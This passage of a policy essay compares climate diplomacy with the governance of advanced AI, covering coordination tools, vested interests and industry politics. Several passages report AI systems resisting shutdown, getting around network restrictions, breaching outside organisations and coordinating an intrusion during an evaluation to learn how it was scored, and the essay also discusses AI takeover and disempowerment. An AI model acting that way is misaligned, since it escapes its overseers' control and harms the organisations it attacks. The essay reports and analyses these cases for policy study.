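A rough calculation shows why the higher target is harder to reach. A player who contributes nothing and sees the group fail keeps 4 tokens. If the threshold is 100 and everyone contributes a fair share of 20, each player keeps 20 tokens, a gain of 16 over that outcome. If the threshold is 150, the fair share is 30 and each player keeps only 10, a gain of 6. A player who contributes 30 and sees the group fail keeps just 1. The better the players know the threshold, the more clearly they can see this risk. The result supports the view that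 perfect information can fail when a limit costs too much to meet, although in this game the cost was high from the start rather than growing while the players waited.

### Rich players, poor players and pledges

In most of these games everyone starts with the same amount. Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues (2011) introduced inequality in a ten-round game for six players with a known threshold. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, the computer forced three players to contribute the maximum during the first three rounds and the other three to contribute nothing, which left half the group poorer than the other half. The players chose for themselves in the remaining seven rounds.

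The rich players kept the advantage they had inherited and still contributed much less than the poor ones. In another version, players could announce in rounds 4 and 7 how much they intended to give by the end. These pledges were not binding, but they greatly raised the chance of avoiding the disaster. Rich players could signal that they would make up for the poor players' smaller means, and poor players were willing to trust them. The useful information was about other players' intentions, since everyone already knew the threshold.

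Interim targets can help in a similar way. Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave some groups an extra threshold to reach by the middle of the game. Their contributions rose towards that point, fell sharply and then rose again. These groups were modestly more likely to reach the final threshold.

### A player who would lose from success

The rich players in Tavoni's game had more to contribute, but the disaster would still have hurt them, and avoiding it would have cost them only their contributions. In 2013 Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Robert May and Stuart West varied both the players' wealth and their exposure to the disaster, and found that groups did badly when the poor faced the greater risk. Their game is closer to climate politics, but like the other threshold games described above, it has no player whose assets would lose value if the group succeeded, as an oil exporter's might.

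Barrett and Dannenberg's game doesn't include a player who loses more from success than from failure. Suppose that one of the ten players owned an asset worth €20 that would become worthless if the group reached the threshold. Failure would cost this player €15 and success would cost €20, so the player would prefer failure even if the group knew exactly where the threshold was.

The other nine could succeed without the owner, because together they can buy 180 chips and need only about 150. If the rules required all ten to agree, the nine could compensate the owner. A little over €5 would be enough to make the owner prefer success. Each of the nine would pay about €0.56 to avoid a loss of €15. But if the asset were worth €200, the owner would need more than €185, while the nine together would avoid a loss of only €135, so no payment could satisfy everyone.

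The owner could also try to make the threshold look less certain. Four of ten groups were sure of safety when the range was 145–155, and none were when it was 140–160. A player who wanted the group to fail might only need to make the others unsure of the threshold by another five chips in each direction, without persuading anyone that the danger was imaginary.

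## What AI coordination tools could change

If all ten players in the last game had to agree, nine could have paid the asset owner a little over €5 to accept success. But someone would have had to learn what the asset was worth, split the payment, and make sure both sides kept the bargain. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes AI tools for these jobs, and Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) adds tools for forecasting and scenarios.

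The table lists each tool's closest counterpart in climate policy and the terms the tool would change in the signing test, p × b − c − t ≥ 0.

| Tool | Nearest climate counterpart | Effect on the signing test |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts and scenarios | Climate projections, DICE, C-ROADS | Corrects p and b |
| Facilitation | A COP presidency's consultations | Lowers t |
| Negotiation through a neutral mediator | None in the climate talks | Lowers t, and offsets c with side payments |
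| Confidential verification | Satellites and national reports | Lowers t, and can change b and c |
| Arbitration | Expert reviews, which cannot punish | Lowers t |
| AI delegates | National delegations | Lowers t |
| Analysis of governance rules | Legal advice on the COP's voting rules | Can lower or raise c |

### Forecasts and scenarios

A user would type a question in ordinary language. The system would turn it into several precise questions with checkable answers, look up how often similar things have happened, search for other evidence and return probabilities. Forethought judged in February 2026 that current systems already forecast about as well as strong human performers, but that their calibration is inconsistent and they often fail to recognise questions unlike those they have handled before.

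Climate modellers could start from well-tested physics and a long temperature record, but nobody has a comparable theory of when people might lose control of an AI system, and there are few past cases to count. Governments may therefore disagree about how likely that is for longer than they disagreed about warming, even with better forecasting tools.

The scenario tool would simulate a situation hundreds of times. AI systems would play the governments and companies, and another would be the game master, deciding what follows from their choices. The World Climate role-play is similar, but it ran the players' pledges through a tested climate model. A biased game master would distort every run, and Forethought points out that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030.

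### Facilitation and negotiation

An AI facilitator would interview each member of a group privately, map where they agree and disagree, and revise a proposal until most could accept it. Forethought has in mind groups of 3 to 300 people, enough for one delegate from every government at a COP. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine (2024), an early version, drafts group statements from participants' written opinions. In its published test, people preferred its drafts to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The participants were members of the British public who, unlike COP delegates, had no government instructions to follow.

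A facilitator might have cleared up the conflicting counts at Antalya of how many governments supported stronger wording on fossil fuels. A private survey could have shown whether the counts referred to the same proposal, though it would not have made the governments answer honestly.

With negotiation tools, each party would tell its own AI delegate what it wants, and the delegates would talk through a neutral mediator. The mediator could use confidential information from every party to search for a deal that suits them all, then propose it without revealing that information. 80,000 Hours imagines such a system simulating thousands of hours of bargaining before it makes a proposal. Researchers have had language models bargain with one another, but over much simpler matters than a treaty. Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes uses is not possible today.

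#### The incentive to lie to the mediator

Even a secure mediator would have to deal with parties that misstate their position. Suppose a limit would bring country B a net gain of 6 and cost country A either 1 or 5. Only A knows which, and B thinks the two equally likely. B's gain exceeds A's cost in both cases. If B offers A 5, A always accepts, but B keeps only 1. If B offers 1, A accepts half the time, and B keeps 5 when A accepts, so B gains 2.5 on average. B therefore makes the low offer, and half the time the two countries miss a deal that could have benefited both. Asking A about its costs does not help, because A would claim 5 either way.

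The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know privately what a deal is worth to them, and nobody can be sure that it is worth making, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile deal unless an outsider adds money. Forethought accepts that people will sometimes still gain by misstating what a deal is worth to them, and hopes to build mediators that make this rarely worth trying.

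A mediator that could inspect A's records would do better, because it could set the payment at A's true loss plus 0.25. B would then expect to keep 2.75, A would come out slightly ahead, and the deal would always go through. This is probably the best argument for combining negotiation tools with confidential inspection, since neither would get this result alone.

However, records mostly cover the past, and a country's loss from a limit depends on what it would have earned later. Even if Saudi Arabia were honest, it could not say exactly what its oil will sell for in 2045. The mediator could address this uncertainty by tying payments to later prices or profits, as the negotiators did with the seabed model.

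### Confidential verification

Two parties that want to check a promise could jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on its questions. The auditor would read all of one party's data and ask for anything that seemed to be missing. It would report to both parties its conclusions, how good its access had been, and whether anyone had tried to mislead it. The auditor's operators would then delete the data.

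A tool like this might have eased China's objection to outside inspection at Copenhagen. But Forethought considers it one of the harder tools to build, because useful versions must be very reliable. It suggests starting with legal and financial audits, and with prototypes that try to detect when they have been placed in a fake environment. False inputs could mislead an auditor. If it had read only the Chinese power stations' own figures, for example, it would have approved reported sulphur cuts that satellites did not detect.

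Satellites also have one advantage over the auditor because they don't need a government's permission. A government can refuse to let an AI system read its files, and it may have an innocent reason for refusing.

Forethought proposes a related tool for holding domestic institutions to account. It would compare what an institution tells the public with its internal records, inside a secure system that no person can browse, and flag contradictions. Applied to Exxon, it might have compared the company's own projections with its chief executives' public doubts about climate models. Forethought expects that continuous access to such records would probably require new laws, and that the institutions may resist. A legislature might therefore have to overcome their opposition before the tool could expose any contradictions.

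### AI delegates and the analysis of rules

Many of these tools depend on AI delegates that represent a person or group faithfully. A delegate would learn what they want from interviews and documents, bargain for them, and return with questions when something important came up. Forethought says that nobody has worked out how to make a system serve people's deeper interests instead of pleasing them in the short term. It suggests practising on low-stakes questions, such as where to set an office thermostat.

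An AI delegate that faithfully represented a government could save it time without making agreement much easier. Human diplomats already represent their governments fairly well, and they often refuse a deal because their governments have told them to. Small countries could gain more, since they often cannot afford enough experts to follow every negotiation at a COP.

Forethought uses the term "charter tech" for tools that analyse governance rules. Such a tool would read a constitution or draft treaty, model who gains power under it, predict how parties might abuse it and suggest safer wording. Forethought would test early versions on online communities and open-source software projects, because these change their rules often enough to check the predictions.

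The COP's lack of a voting rule shows how AI coordination tools could help or backfire. In 1995 the oil exporters and their American advisers understood that majority voting would hurt the exporters' interests, and they blocked it. A tool might have shown other governments how much they would lose without majority voting. But it would also show every potential loser which rules to resist. In some of the game-theoretic models, countries sign because they do not know who will lose, so a tool that identified the losers would remove that reason to sign.

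### Why climate history may understate the tools

Most climate tools described the world by projecting warming, pricing damage or locating leaks, and people still had to find a deal themselves. The climate talks are therefore weak evidence about how well a tool that searches for deals would work.

Negotiators may have missed possible deals. The head of the German shipowners' association thought the EU could have saved the carbon price on shipping by offering to adapt its own regional charge. At Antalya, by the Turkish presidency's account, Saudi Arabia had accepted wording on fossil fuels before trade became the obstacle. A mediator that knew each side's private limits might have combined fossil fuels and trade in one deal. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the negotiations, so these deals may not have been as close as the accounts suggest.

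Checkable promises could also change how much a party gains by signing. The free rider in the first section would have refused even in the early case, because it expected to enjoy 8 of the 10 units of benefit whether or not it signed. Now suppose the other countries promise to restrain themselves only if it does too, and everyone can check. Signing then brings it all 10 units, so the sum becomes 0.5 × 10 − 3 − 1 = +1 and it signs. Emissions monitoring never worked this way, because governments did not make their own cuts depend so strictly on anyone else's. Europe, for example, ratified Kyoto after the United States had left.

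Verification could even lower c for rivals. The signing test has no separate term for rivalry, but some of what a country would lose by limiting AI is its position relative to a competitor, and it keeps that position if the competitor stops too. Suppose the fear of losing position accounts for 5 of the 12 units of c in the late case. If verification removes that fear, c falls to 7 and the party signs with 2.3 to spare. American senators had a similar worry in 1997, when they objected to exempting developing countries from emissions caps. Better monitoring could not have met that objection, because those countries had refused caps and inspectors would have had nothing to check.

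### Who would pay the losers

The remaining 7 units are real losses, and even a clever mediator cannot cover them. It can work out that a transfer of 3 would satisfy everyone, but a parliament or company still has to supply the money.

Climate finance and the ozone fund moved money from richer countries to poorer ones. Compensation for a limit on advanced AI would go largely the other way. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body, reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and that China has 15%. Few other governments could afford to compensate the owners of that computing power, or justify doing so to voters. The two leaders could each accept limits in exchange for the other doing the same, as described above, but each would still have to deal with its own companies and investors.

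The payments that governments are discussing have a different purpose. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes a proposal at November's AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, for regional pools of AI chips that would give countries a basic level of computing power. The pools could win developing countries' support for common rules, but they offer nothing to the companies that would have to hold back.

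### What would bind the parties

Forethought's answer for ordinary contracts is an AI arbitrator. It would gather evidence from both sides, give its reasons, and release money held in escrow or impose a penalty. Parties could appeal to human auditors and, in the end, to the courts. The amount they would have to deposit depends on how likely they are to be caught:

deposit × chance of detection ≥ gain from cheating

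If cheating is worth 6 and inspectors catch half of the cheats, the deposit must be at least 12 to deter cheating. If they catch 95%, about 6.3 is enough. Better verification therefore reduces the deposit needed, in theory by almost half in this example.

But someone has to hold the deposit where the depositor cannot take it back. A regulator did this for the factories in Surat. No institution has that power over the United States or China, and Forethought acknowledges that arbitration is useful only where the legal system enforces the result or the contract enforces itself. Without such enforcement, an agreement can fail for reasons other than a lack of information. In 2021 governments agreed through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on a minimum corporate tax of 15%. According to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, the effort unravelled when President Trump withdrew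 the United States on returning to office.

Loss of market access is a more realistic penalty, as it was in the ozone treaty. French President Emmanuel Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before entering markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. But market power can also be used to block limits. In the shipping vote, the country with the largest market used trade threats to stop one.

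The Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch doubts that governments should wait for a global deal. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, says negotiating one would take years while companies carried on. He thinks European and American authorities could act now by enforcing existing laws and making developers liable, as cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports. If he is right, the authorities lack the will to regulate, which coordination tools do not supply.

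### Scientific panels on the IPCC's pattern

Governments have already copied one climate institution in creating the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The second edition appeared in February 2026 and paid particular attention to AI agents, which use tools such as web browsers to carry out tasks on their own. Experts warn that unreliability matters more in agents because people have less control over what the agents do, according to DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published*.

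Bengio and several officials discussed the report at a summit in New Delhi on 20 February, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The next day 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration supporting secure and trustworthy AI. The declaration contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*.

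The UN panel is newer. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, says the General Assembly created it in August 2025 and its 40 members serve from February 2026 to February 2029. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

#### How the UN panel differs from the IPCC

The IPCC takes six or seven years over each assessment, and governments approve its summaries. The UN's AI panel must report every year and can publish shorter briefs in between. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes how governments argued over the panel's independence. Developing countries wanted some government guidance, while richer ones opposed any channel for political influence. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, but four of the panel's 40 experts work mainly for large American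 technology companies.

Governments find it harder to disown a text they have approved line by line, but they can also delay it, as Saudi Arabia, India and Kenya tried to do with the next IPCC reports. The AI panel can publish quickly, but no government has to accept what it publishes.

In a preliminary report released on 1 July 2026, the panel said that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to decide but may get it too late to act on. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi* reports that a later brief on AI agents told governments not to wait until scientists understand exactly how accidents happen. This fits the signing test, in which a limit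 can become more burdensome while a party waits for certainty.

#### Effects so far

The panel presented its findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Delegations from 163 countries attended. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the outcome was a co-chairs' summary that listed areas of convergence, such as closing the gap in access to AI and protecting children.

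In September Finland and Norway launched a call for control of the most advanced AI models, signed by 22 leaders. It asks for mandatory testing before release and for UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the call is not binding and that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed.

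The panel may have helped make this possible. But *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, begins its case with recent incidents in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Those incidents may have influenced these leaders more than the assessments did.

In Bridgetown two months later, António Guterres asked governments to develop a shared framework for managing AI risks within a year. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that the framework was neither a treaty nor a regulation and that the summit would not negotiate an outcome. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* also reports him saying that the world was in a good position analytically and that action had to catch up. Guterres had made a similar point when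 the panel's report came out, saying, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026).

No binding international rule has followed from either body's work. It is early to hold this against them, since the UN panel's members began their term only in February 2026 and its first full report is due in 2027. A quick start to negotiations would not prove much either, because talks on the climate convention opened soon after the IPCC's first assessment and produced no emissions caps.

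### Ownership, obstruction and persuasion

European governments trusted the RAINS model partly because neither side of the Cold War controlled the institute that built it. AI mediators would have a less neutral origin. The UN panel reports that companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models. A mediator in talks on limiting AI could therefore run on a model whose maker would lose money if the talks succeeded. If every party's delegate used the same few models, the delegates would also share those models' blind spots.

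Forethought's remedy is a mediator with transparent code and cryptographic protection, run by a trusted third party. Parties could also compare proposals from several competing models. But the panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced systems, so they would have to rely on someone else's assurance that the mediator is neutral.

An AI system can be biased without anyone intending it. *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance* (Machen and Pearce, 2025) argues that a system searching for the best policy must weigh competing goals, and that these weights are political choices hidden from the public. The system may discard options before anyone debates them, and undervalue things that are hard to count, such as local knowledge of the land. A human mediator also has preferences, but delegates can argue with the mediator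 about them.

#### Help for blocking coalitions

A tool that helps governments organise a treaty will also help others organise against it. Opponents have an advantage wherever a treaty needs a large majority. If 100 governments vote and adoption takes two-thirds, supporters need 67 votes and opponents need 34. A tool that halves the effort of winning each vote helps both sides, but supporters still have to win about twice as many. Before the shipping vote in October 2025, the American government already knew from a roll call which countries to press. With a good forecasting tool, it could also have predicted which of them would give way most easily.

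Forethought reasonably replies that easier coordination should help large, scattered groups more than small ones. Small groups with a clear common interest can usually organise without new technology, which is how cartels form, but large groups often cannot. A million people who each lose a little from warming have more to gain from an organising tool than six oil companies whose executives already know one another.

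The effect of AI coordination tools depends on who can afford them and who adopts them first. Forethought warns that negotiation and facilitation may need a lot of computing power, which would favour wealthy users, and that diplomats will probably adopt the tools more slowly than businesses. Companies could then have years of practice before most foreign ministries start. 80,000 Hours recommends deliberate efforts to make the tools widely available, because powerful actors will otherwise get the best ones first.

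#### Persuasion and abuse

AI systems are also getting better at changing people's minds. Experiments have found that they can shift people's political views in conversation, sometimes more than human debaters can. An interest group could use these systems to spread doubt. In Melnick's model, doubt benefits such a group most while the public is undecided, and a more persuasive group could prolong that period.

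People with accurate information can use persuasive AI too. Forethought also proposes tools that flag misleading sentences and show how reliable a speaker has been. These would help readers who want to be corrected, but Kahan's survey suggests that others might choose whichever tool defended their group's view.

Forethought warns that confidential coordination could help companies fix prices, criminals organise, or a small group plan a coup. It still thinks careful development is worth the risk, partly because someone will build these tools anyway and partly because society may need them to get through the arrival of advanced AI. But it calls whether the tools would do more good than harm an open question.

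80,000 Hours is more reassuring because it argues that few people have truly malicious intentions, but people with vested interests can oppose an agreement without malice. The miners' unions that opposed the Kyoto treaty wished nobody harm, and a better negotiating tool would have helped them defend their members' jobs.

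## AI companies, AI agents and the growth of interests against limits

Governments might use coordination tools to agree on limits on AI. Under many of those limits, the companies that build AI models would lose money, and so would their investors, suppliers and customers. This group is growing quickly. Some researchers think AI agents could one day join it, if they come to control money or resist being switched off. Coal and oil have no interests of their own, so climate policy provides no precedent for this.

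### How AI could become entrenched

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. It argues that governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers has a reason to keep them educated and fairly content. If AI does most of the work, that reason weakens, even if people can still vote.

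AI can replace human workers without anyone planning it. A firm whose managers check every decision may lose business to a faster one that lets AI decide. Firms can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for their staff but not for software. Once people expect a job to disappear, fewer of them train for it, which makes the change harder to reverse.

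An example with invented numbers shows how dependence raises c, the cost of a limit in the signing test. An insurer pays 100 people a total of $6m a year to handle claims, then replaces them with AI agents that cost $2m a year. If a government bans the agents a month later, the insurer rehires its staff and loses the yearly saving of $4m. After five years, the agents are no better, but the old staff have other jobs and few people have learned the work. A ban then costs the insurer $12m in the first year, made up of the same $4m, $3m for recruitment and training, and $5m in lost business.

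| Step | Evidence by late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Investors sink capital into chips and data centres | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year | Observed |
| Firms and public services come to depend on AI | More firms use it, but few data show how hard it would be to stop | Partly observed |
| Pensions and public budgets rely on AI profits | Pension funds own AI shares, and some local governments rely on data centre taxes | Partly observed |
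| The industry spends money to shape the rules | Large donations to election groups | Observed |
| Agents hold resources or act to keep their role | Some systems have resisted shutdown in tests | Mostly conjecture |
| People permanently lose the power to change course | None | Conjecture |

Pension savers already have money in the AI industry. The chip designer Nvidia is worth more than $5 trillion, according to Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future. Any pension fund that tracks the American stock market owns part of Nvidia. By comparison, all private oil and gas companies together were worth about $6 trillion in 2023.

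Public budgets depend on AI much less. Officials in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, say that taxes on data centres provide more than a third of the county's general revenue. But no national government is known to get most of its income from AI. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that did so to oil exporters, whose governments don't need their citizens' taxes and so can pay less attention to them.

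*Position* (2026) makes the same comparison and proposes a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process. It argues that governments should pass the tax before they lose the incentive to look after their people. Its claim that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong, since both governments spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little say. A token tax could also give finance ministries a new reason to oppose limits on AI if they come to rely on the revenue.

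Armed forces may also become dependent on AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a country that removed AI from its military could no longer match rivals that kept it.

#### Agents with their own resources

The evidence that agents will defend an economic position is thin. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to a chatbot called Truth Terminal, but the chatbot's human creator managed the money. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses a more formal arrangement, in which AI agents would run corporations called "A-corps". It acknowledges that successful A-corps would accumulate wealth and might come to control much of the economy, but argues that governments could tax and redistribute that wealth and that people would keep the power to vote and regulate.

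Agents have already worked together against their developers' wishes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR, which tests AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. The attack shows that agents can coordinate to do well at a task, but it is not evidence that they want to protect their jobs or property.

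### Objections to the account

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. American screenwriters, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI.

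The machine-breakers are a weak precedent, since Jedlička accepts that their direct effect was often short-lived. He also expects some people to fight for the industry, and thinks employees of AI companies, their suppliers and others who earn their living from the technology could form an "AI-loyalist" bloc with money and political power. So he doubts that societies will drift passively into dependence, but he expects vested interests to grow.

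Other critics question whether dependence leads to a loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people often delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the rules. By its definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

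These are good reasons to doubt the catastrophe that Kulveit and colleagues fear, but they matter less for agreement on limits. Governments always had the power to close coal mines, but mostly chose not to because closing them was expensive and unpopular. Limits on AI could become too expensive and unpopular in the same way long before people lost control.

### The size of the stake in 2026

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725bn in 2026, up from $410bn the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Amazon and Alphabet later raised their planned spending. The 2026 figures are plans, and some of the money is for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

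The revenue figures for the leading developers are unaudited and come from unnamed sources. The figure in Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) should be treated with caution, because other reports had put it at just over $40bn about seven weeks earlier. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) relies on a single source. Both figures are recent sales projected over a full year, so neither company has necessarily earned that much in any twelve months.

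AI use is growing more slowly than investment in AI. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to census figures in the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1bn were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. So far, then, a limit would cost many firms less than the industry's investment suggests.

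### Election money on both sides

American law requires groups to report what they spend on federal elections, so these figures are more reliable than the revenue estimates. Most of the money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts. Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the main donors to Leading the Future, a network that favours faster AI development and a single set of national rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) puts its funding at $125m. Public First Action, a rival group that wants more government oversight, raised $80m, half of it from Anthropic.

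Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180m in donations from AI developers, executives and investors, and says the industry is following the example of "Big Oil". That comparison fits only part of the money. By 20 October, the groups favouring faster development had spent about $34m on federal races and the groups favouring stronger safeguards had spent $39m, according to CNBC figures in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

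CNBC gives the total as $78.5m, slightly more than those two sums. That is roughly consistent with White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, which puts combined AI and cryptocurrency spending at $250m. Crypto accounted for about $170m of this, leaving about $80m for AI. The AI groups had raised far more than that, so they may have plenty left for later elections.

The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written state AI safety rules and was running for Congress. The two networks spent between $21m and $23m on his Democratic primary, depending on the count. The group backed by Anthropic outspent its opponents by almost two to one, but Bores lost 39% to 35%.

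The networks then mostly withdrew from close contests. A few days before the November elections, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told Sledge that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become. In CNBC's poll, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passed rules, and 63% opposed a data centre within ten miles of their home.

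One late exception was South Carolina, where a new group linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8m to support Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Most of the other Republicans that AI super PACs backed also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

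Voters may have rejected these candidates for reasons other than AI. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses such elections, and that voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. The results still give some support to Jedlička's argument about resistance. By contrast, opponents of limits lobbied more effectively in the fight over the Waxman–Markey climate bill.

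### Pauses, a letter and a voluntary accord

The AI companies also reacted differently from Exxon when their own evidence alarmed them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent got around network restrictions during training, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

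Anthropic's models breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. The company then stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The industry's employees made their own case in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. On 9 September OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that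 an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

These actions are evidence against a simple comparison with oil companies, but they have limits. Each company decided when to end its own pause. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after letting its largest training run go ahead. In February, Anthropic had weakened its pledge to stop development when safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

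National rules could also serve the companies' interests. The *Los Angeles Times* article "I got crushed" (2026) reports that OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI, while Anthropic also supports stricter state laws. A weak national law that replaced state laws could leave OpenAI with fewer obligations. Oil companies likewise valued some federal regulation because it protected them from lawsuits.

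President Trump did not take up the calls for mandatory rules. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but is voluntary and unenforceable in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). As with the repeal of the endangerment finding, the government favoured less regulation than part of the industry did.

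### Where AI differs from fossil fuels

| | Fossil fuels | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of growth | Carbon dioxide emissions rose about 70% in 32 years | Four companies planned to invest 77% more in a single year |
| Working life | About 40 years for a coal plant | About five or six years for servers in company accounts |
| Producers | Thousands of companies and billions of users | A few leading developers, mostly American or Chinese |
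| Substitutes | Solar, wind and batteries, now often cheaper | Human work and less capable models |
| Military rivalry | Armed forces need fuel, but few governments see emissions as a source of power | Leading governments expect a military advantage |
| Ability to bargain | None | Agents could negotiate and persuade |

The short life of chips should make AI easier to limit. If owners bought the same number each year and each chip lasted five years, half the stock would be gone two and a half years after a ban on new chips. The same calculation for coal plants gives 20 years. But data centre buildings and the power plants that supply them last much longer than chips, and Nvidia's value depends on selling more chips. Replacing chips also doesn't bring back the claims staff an insurer has lost. AI may therefore become entrenched more through lost skills and changed habits than through equipment.

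The small number of producers is another advantage, as it was in the ozone talks, but it may not last because more companies could learn to build advanced systems. A small group of rich companies can also organise easily against a rule.

Rivalry between governments makes limits harder to agree on. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that efforts to govern AI internationally have failed because of competing interests, not a lack of foresight. The United States has little reason to restrain its own industry through a treaty, and China cannot accept inspections that expose its models and training methods. A confidential AI auditor might help with China's objection, but it would not give the United States a reason to restrain its industry.

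#### When the regulated activity can bargain

Companies can already use agents to lobby and negotiate for them, whether or not the agents have goals of their own. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers a more distant case, in which a powerful AI bargains with people directly. It argues that trade and property rights protect people only while

AI's dependence on people + AI's cost of conflict > share that people need

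Suppose people need 30 units of a resource that an AI could take. If the AI would lose 25 units by doing without people and 15 in a conflict with them, its total loss of 40 would exceed the 30 it would gain, so it has reason to leave them their share. If it learns to run its own factories and the loss from doing without people falls to 5, the total falls to 20 and it no longer has that reason.

The argument assumes that the AI wants resources people have. If it could get everything it wanted elsewhere, people would lose nothing when bargaining broke down. The argument also conflicts with what *How to Count AIs* replies, that people would keep the vote and the power to regulate. But a law restrains an AI only if someone can still enforce it, and no evidence shows whether people could do so against a system far more capable than they are. Today's agents run on chips and electricity that companies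 control, so the argument remains conjecture.

### Lessons that others draw from climate policy

Several writers have compared the two problems directly. Wiener and Rowell (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*, look to climate policy for lessons about AI that could endanger humanity. Resources offers four lessons from climate and energy policy:

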